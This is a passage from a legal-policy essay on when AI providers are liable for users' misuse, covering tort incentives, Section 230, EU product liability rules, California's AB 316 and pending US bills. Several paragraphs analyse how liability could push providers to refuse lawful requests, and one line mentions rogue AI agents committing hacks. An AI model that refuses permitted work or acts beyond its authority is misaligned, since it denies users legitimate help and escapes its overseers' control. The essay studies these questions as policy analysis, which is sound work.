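Ramakrishnan extends the point to tort liability in general. A company that investigates a risk can cite the investigation as proof of care, but the investigation also creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, the most damaging allegation is that OpenAI staff had wanted to warn the police. The plaintiffs could not allege this if the company's monitoring had not flagged the shooter's account.

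Strict liability would not remove this incentive. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still want evidence of it to obtain larger awards. Evidence of causation would become more valuable to them, and so more dangerous to the company. Ramakrishnan worries about this especially with AI because so much of the expertise about its risks is inside the companies that develop it. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm and disclose it, or fail to hire independent evaluators, though he doubts any such change would be enough without regulation in advance.

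A control rule might also leave the public less informed. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have to investigate what the company did, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that such investigations have contributed to car recalls. He doubts the loss would be large in AI cases, because plaintiffs seeking punitive damages already look for evidence of fault. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

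### Refusals, identity checks and surveillance

Liability can also push a provider towards the wrong precaution. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a model that is useful both for defending computers and for attacking them. The developer can train the model to refuse requests that suggest bad intent, or it can check users' identities, with software and human reviewers, and give approved users a version that answers readily. If the developer were vicariously liable for the model's own negligence, he argues, it would have some reason to prefer refusals even if identity checks prevented as much harm or more, because liability would depend on how careful the model was, and the checks take place outside the model.

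That problem comes from treating the model as the wrongdoer. If the provider instead had to pay for whatever its users did, it would want the precaution that prevented the most harm for the money. But identity checks would help a plaintiff satisfy the control test, because a provider that knows who its users are can exclude specific people. A provider that hoped to win on control might therefore decide not to introduce the checks.

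Treating each model as a separate wrongdoer could even discourage a company from sharing warnings between its systems. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one chatbot and a week later gets dangerous information from another on the same site. The second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation, so its answer may not have been careless, although the company could have passed the warning on.

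If providers are liable for their customers' misuse, they will want to watch those customers more closely. *The New Gatekeepers* describes companies that have to write inspection rights into their contracts and punish business partners they catch breaking the rules. It warns that a badly designed system would give these companies "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A deployer that serves doctors or lawyers might reasonably object to a provider inspecting its users' requests. The inspection rights would also help a copyright owner prove that the provider had control.

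Some providers would block lawful requests as well. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that regulatory duties to reduce the risks of downstream modification may make upstream developers too restrictive, although they still expect such duties to be necessary. How much harm a refusal does depends on what else the user can do. Arrow and colleagues noted that people could use file-sharing software to distribute the Bible, but that this added little when so many websites already offered free copies. By the same reasoning, refusing to print full song lyrics does little harm if a licensed website has them, but refusing to draft a genuine fraud warning for a small bank may do more.

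### When the provider cannot pay

Supporters justify vicarious liability partly on the ground that the wrongdoer cannot pay, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt the provider too. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would leave a 1 per cent chance of the disaster, an advanced one costing $50 million would leave 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million would leave 0.1 per cent.

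If the developer could pay in full, its cost under strict liability would be lowest with the comprehensive programme, at $400 million including expected damages, compared with $2.01 billion for the basic programme. But it can lose no more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million with the basic programme and $5 million with the comprehensive one. With the cost of precautions added, the basic programme comes to $60 million and the comprehensive one to $205 million, so the developer would choose the basic programme.

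Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a developer a better incentive, because it can escape liability by taking enough care. On his figures, this works only up to a point. If the advanced programme counted as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, because its expected loss would be only $100 million even if it took no precautions and faced a 2 per cent chance of disaster. He accepts that liability cannot give developers enough incentive to prevent harm on this scale, and that a developer already facing ruin might gamble on riskier projects to save itself.

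### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour could preserve the incentive to monitor without making the provider liable for all the misuse it fails to detect. Arrow and colleagues approved of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because it combines immunity with duties. A company that removes material in good faith after a complaint is protected from liability if the removal was wrong, but it must tell the person who posted the material and follow a procedure for restoring it. They also suggested that innocent companies might face only a court order to change their conduct, with no damages.

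That Act would be a poor model for misuse that nobody reports. As Ochoa explains, it does not require companies to monitor their services, and courts remove its protection only when a company knows of specific infringements. A provider with the same protection could wait for complaints. A safe harbour that required the $300,000 monitoring programme would work better in the example. The provider would pay $300,000 instead of $700,000, and it would release the weights only if doing so reduced its profit by less than $300,000. However, the victims would bear the remaining $400,000, and somebody would have to keep the required programme up to date as models and frauds changed.

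Insurance would help only if the insurer could tell careful providers from careless ones. An insurer that could check might charge a provider $1,000,000 without monitoring and $400,000 with it, so the provider would still have a reason to monitor. If the insurer charged every provider the same, monitoring would cost the provider $300,000 and save it nothing. Ramakrishnan also doubts that insurers could price the risk well, because people can misuse or modify a general-purpose model in so many ways.

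### What companies have done so far

AI companies have taken some costly precautions even though no court has held them liable for users they know nothing about. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic gave organisations including some operators of critical infrastructure access to a powerful model before releasing it more widely. In February 2026 OpenAI began letting users verify their identity to use its models for risky cybersecurity work. Ramakrishnan does not attribute either decision to liability. Concern for reputation, fear of regulation and a wish to prevent harm could each explain them.

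The evidence on testing is also mixed. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI relied on its pre-release testing and published safety results, so at least one company has found its own investigations useful in court. This does not show which risks a company chose not to study. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models contrast the frank advice of a knowledgeable friend with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The company has evidently considered the problem, but the passage does not show that any of its models refuses more because of lawsuits.

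The best evidence that liability can make companies withdraw products comes from the vaccine industry. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market, and cites research finding that new vaccines appeared after Congress gave manufacturers liability protection. However, those manufacturers faced claims over their own products, not over crimes committed by customers.

No one has tested whether the control test would make AI providers monitor more carefully, or whether it would lead them to release weights, abandon identity checks or refuse more lawful requests.

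## Whether statutes make providers answerable for downstream use

Legislatures can settle by statute the questions about control that courts have left open. They have sometimes made people liable for wrongs they neither committed nor knew about, and sometimes later removed that liability. American lawmakers have done both for wrongs involving cars.

### Car owners and rental companies

Under ordinary agency law, someone who lends a car to a friend is not liable for the friend's bad driving, because the friend is not working for the owner. Some states changed this by statute. New York, for example, makes an owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with the owner's permission. Because liability rests on permission rather than control, the injured person does not have to prove that the owner could have directed the driver or knew that the driver was careless.

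Such laws were hard on rental companies, which let thousands of strangers drive their cars, so Congress limited the companies' liability in 2005. Under the U.S. Code's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, often called the Graves Amendment, a company that rents or leases vehicles as a business is not liable under state law "by reason of being the owner", provided it was not negligent or guilty of a crime. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Real Renter’s Insurance*, a law firm's summary, rental companies are no longer vicariously liable under state ownership statutes for their customers' negligence. A company can still be liable for its own carelessness, such as handing the keys to a visibly drunk customer. The amendment does not protect private owners who lend their cars.

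Congress left states free to require insurance. In *Garcia v. Vanguard*, which is unrelated to the chatbot case, a federal court in Florida decided how far that exception went. Auto Rental News reports that the court did not treat Florida's cap on damages as an insurance requirement, and held that the federal law displaced all the state's vicarious claims against owners of rental vehicles.

A provider of hosted access is much like a rental company, since it keeps the model, charges strangers to use it, and forbids misuse in the contract. A state could pass a permission statute for AI, which would give the victims of the fraudulent bank letters the vicarious claim that agency law denies them. Congress could then abolish that claim, as it did for rented cars, and leave only a claim for negligence. But the victims would lose more than people injured by rental cars did. States generally require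 drivers or owners to carry insurance, so a crash victim can usually collect from someone, whereas nobody has to insure the user of a writing tool.

### Section 230 and the words a model writes

In 1996, Congress overturned one form of liability based on control. A year earlier, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards, so a service that screened nothing would have been safer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act provides that an online service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". Where it applies, a service is not liable for posts just because it has the power to delete them. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that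 receiving a complaint about a post does not make the service liable for it.

A model provider's immunity depends on who supplied the information. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its supplier, so a user and a provider could both count. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site for people seeking flatmates was not immune for questions about sex, sexual orientation and children that it required users to answer, but was immune for what they wrote in an open comments box. The court asked whether the service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

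If a swindler pasted in his own letter and asked the model to correct the spelling, the provider would have a good claim to immunity. If he instead asked for a letter telling a bank's customers that their accounts were frozen, the model composed the false statements. The provider could argue that the swindler committed the wrong by sending them to people who would believe them. That argument seems weaker, since the false statements deceived the victims and no other person wrote them.

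Courts have given little guidance on whether Section 230 protects providers from liability for text their models generate. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that such text might fall outside the protection, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants did not rely on Section 230 in their motion to dismiss, so the judge did not rule on the question.

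The provider's own servers produce each answer, which is both the best evidence that it controls the output and the best reason to deny it immunity under Section 230. The statute would not protect the provider from claims over the song lyrics anyway, because it does not affect intellectual property law.

### The European Union's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which uses the word "control" in yet another way, replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old law continues to cover earlier ones. According to the explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text prepared for adoption, software is a product even when customers reach it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts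 as a manufacturer. The recitals also treat a substantially modified product as new, so a large enough update could bring an older model under the new rules.

The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but only if its product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Unlike vicarious liability, this does not require the claimant to show that the user did anything wrong, and the provider owes nothing for the user's crime if the model was not defective.

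The provider's ignorance gives it very little protection. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but under the recitals the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what that company knew. Member states may also remove this defence for some kinds of product.

A product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer can supply software updates for it, or if the manufacturer carries out or consents to a modification or the addition of a component. The copyright test instead concerns control over an infringer's conduct. Control over a product mainly makes the manufacturer responsible for longer. A manufacturer is normally excused if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose an update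 makes a hosted model stop refusing requests for malicious code. If that is a defect, the provider cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe when it went on sale.

A provider of open weights can publish a corrected version but cannot install it for users. Under the recitals, a manufacturer would not be liable for a missing security update if installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner ignored the update.

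#### Components and modifications

A deployer that builds a model into a writing tool is the tool's manufacturer, and the model provider is the maker of a component. Hosted access also seems to be a "related service" under the directive, meaning a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The recitals exclude internet access from that category because it is not part of a product within a manufacturer's control. These rules would therefore exclude an internet access company like Cox, but not a model provider.

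If a defect in the model makes the tool defective, the injured person can recover the whole loss from either the provider or the deployer. The provider has a defence if the defect is due to the deployer's design or instructions, for example if the deployer told the provider to switch off a filter. Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the injured person.

A deployer can also become the manufacturer of a product by making a substantial modification to it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying the modified product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard.

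A provider that fine-tunes a model for a deployer on its own servers controls the modification and remains responsible for the result. It is less clear whether a provider consents to modifications when its open-weights licence allows anyone to make them. The recitals state that merely making it technically possible to connect a component is not consent, but a licence that expressly permits modification goes further. A court could read it as consent, though this would make the provider responsible for changes it never saw.

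#### Other people's crimes and open source

A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. So if a claimant proved a defect, the provider could not escape liability by pointing to the user's crime. Proving a defect may be difficult, because courts have to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which the recitals extend to misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a child's behaviour or a lapse of concentration. Deliberate fraud is very different from either. A claimant would do better to argue that the public is entitled to expect a model to resist criminal misuse, much as it expects software to resist hackers.

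The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a deployer builds such software into a commercial product, the deployer, not the original developer, is liable for its defects. The directive does cover software supplied free of charge in the course of business, and a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service might well be acting commercially. Its licence may also be too restrictive to qualify, since the recitals describe open-source licences as giving everyone the freedom to run and change the software. Releasing the weights is therefore a less reliable way to avoid liability in Europe than it would be under the control test.

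### The AI Act and the directive that Europe withdrew

The EU's AI Act regulates model providers directly. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Williams and colleagues add that providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them and keep them secure. These duties apply whether or not anyone misuses the model, and regulators can fine providers that breach them.

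The Act does not give victims a claim for damages. A breach could still help them under the product liability directive, which requires courts to presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A missing summary of training content would not meet that condition, but a failure to assess a dangerous capability might.

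Some duties pass to downstream businesses. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties for that system. A business that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few businesses to become providers this way. In guidelines published that July, the European Commission suggested that a business becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

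Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a threshold of computing power with an assessment of whether a change to a model adds or amplifies risk, because the threshold alone would miss changes that use little computing power but make the model much more dangerous. They would apply the same test to liability, so that a business that becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the product liability directive. They recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that testers can check whether a harmful output came from it or from the customer's changes. They think the original provider should generally not be liable for risks that arise solely from a customer's use, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

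The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Victims would still have had to prove the fault in most cases, and the directive would not have made providers vicariously liable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who has lost only money must therefore rely on each member state's fault rules, without the proposed help with evidence.

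### California's AB 316

California has passed a narrower law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that courts may struggle to apply rules about foreseeability and blame to systems that learn, because these systems can behave in ways their developers did not foresee. A company might therefore try to escape liability by arguing that the system had acted on its own.

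California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The bill became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*) and took effect at the start of 2026.

AB 316 removes only the defence that the model autonomously caused the harm. It creates no new claim, so the plaintiff must still establish some ground of liability. The defendant may offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, a provider may argue that a swindler caused the harm and that nobody could have foreseen how.

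### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious U.S. federal bill with a published text is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It would also make the developer strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

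This would help the victims of the bank letters considerably, because the bill counts financial injury as harm. They would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. To prove careless design, they would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, perhaps a filter that blocks letters written in banks' names.

The bill would also shift liability from deployers to developers. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was before the court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take on the developer's liability. The bill defines "deployer" broadly enough to include the swindler, who uses the system for his own purposes and would be liable for misusing it.

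Three months earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act, which would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documentation and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and warn professionals about its known limits. A developer would lose the immunity through recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still bring state-law claims for fraud or for conduct outside professional use. The RISE Act would not protect the writing tool's provider, because the tool's users are not professionals serving clients.

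Neither bill has left its first committee, according to the *AI LEAD Act* and *RISE Act of 2025* pages on PolicySoup, a bill tracker. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

In the autumn of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported supporters' argument that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported. The inclusion of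 third parties matters because the people who received the bank letters had no contract with anyone in the chain.

Other proposals combine new duties with limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording probably would not block ordinary negligence law, which does not target AI. AB 316 is harder to classify because it singles out AI but governs what a defendant may argue in court, not how a developer builds a model.

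In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) cites a Reuters report that senators were negotiating a broader bill in September. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach. Even if they could, a duty limited to catastrophic risks would not cover a fraudulent letter.

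Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), also relying on Reuters, reports that Democrats may try to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, but identifies no specific bill.

### The lyrics and the letters under enacted law

None of the enacted laws gives the song's publisher a new claim against a provider that did not know about the copying. Section 230 and AB 316 do not change the American copyright claim. In Europe, the AI Act requires the provider to have a copyright policy, and signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to take measures against infringing outputs. The publisher could complain to regulators if the provider had neglected these duties, but would need copyright law to recover its losses. The product liability directive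 compensates only natural persons and does not cover lost royalties.

The victims of the letters are natural persons, but their claims are little stronger. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Its recitals exclude purely financial loss. In California, AB 316 would stop the provider from blaming the model, but the provider's defence would be that the swindler was to blame. Section 230 might defeat a negligence claim if a court decided that the swindler alone had supplied the letters' content.

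The result could change if the swindler had used the model to write a malicious attachment that erased the recipients' family photographs. In Europe, losing those files would count as damage, and so would the cost of restoring them. If the model was placed on the market after 8 December 2026, the victims could sue the provider without showing that it knew of the swindler or had control over him. They would have to prove that a model which writes such code on request is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Once they had made a plausible case, the court could order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and would presume a defect if it refused. A non-profit group that released the weights outside any commercial activity would not be liable under the directive, but the victims could still sue the company that built the model into its writing tool.
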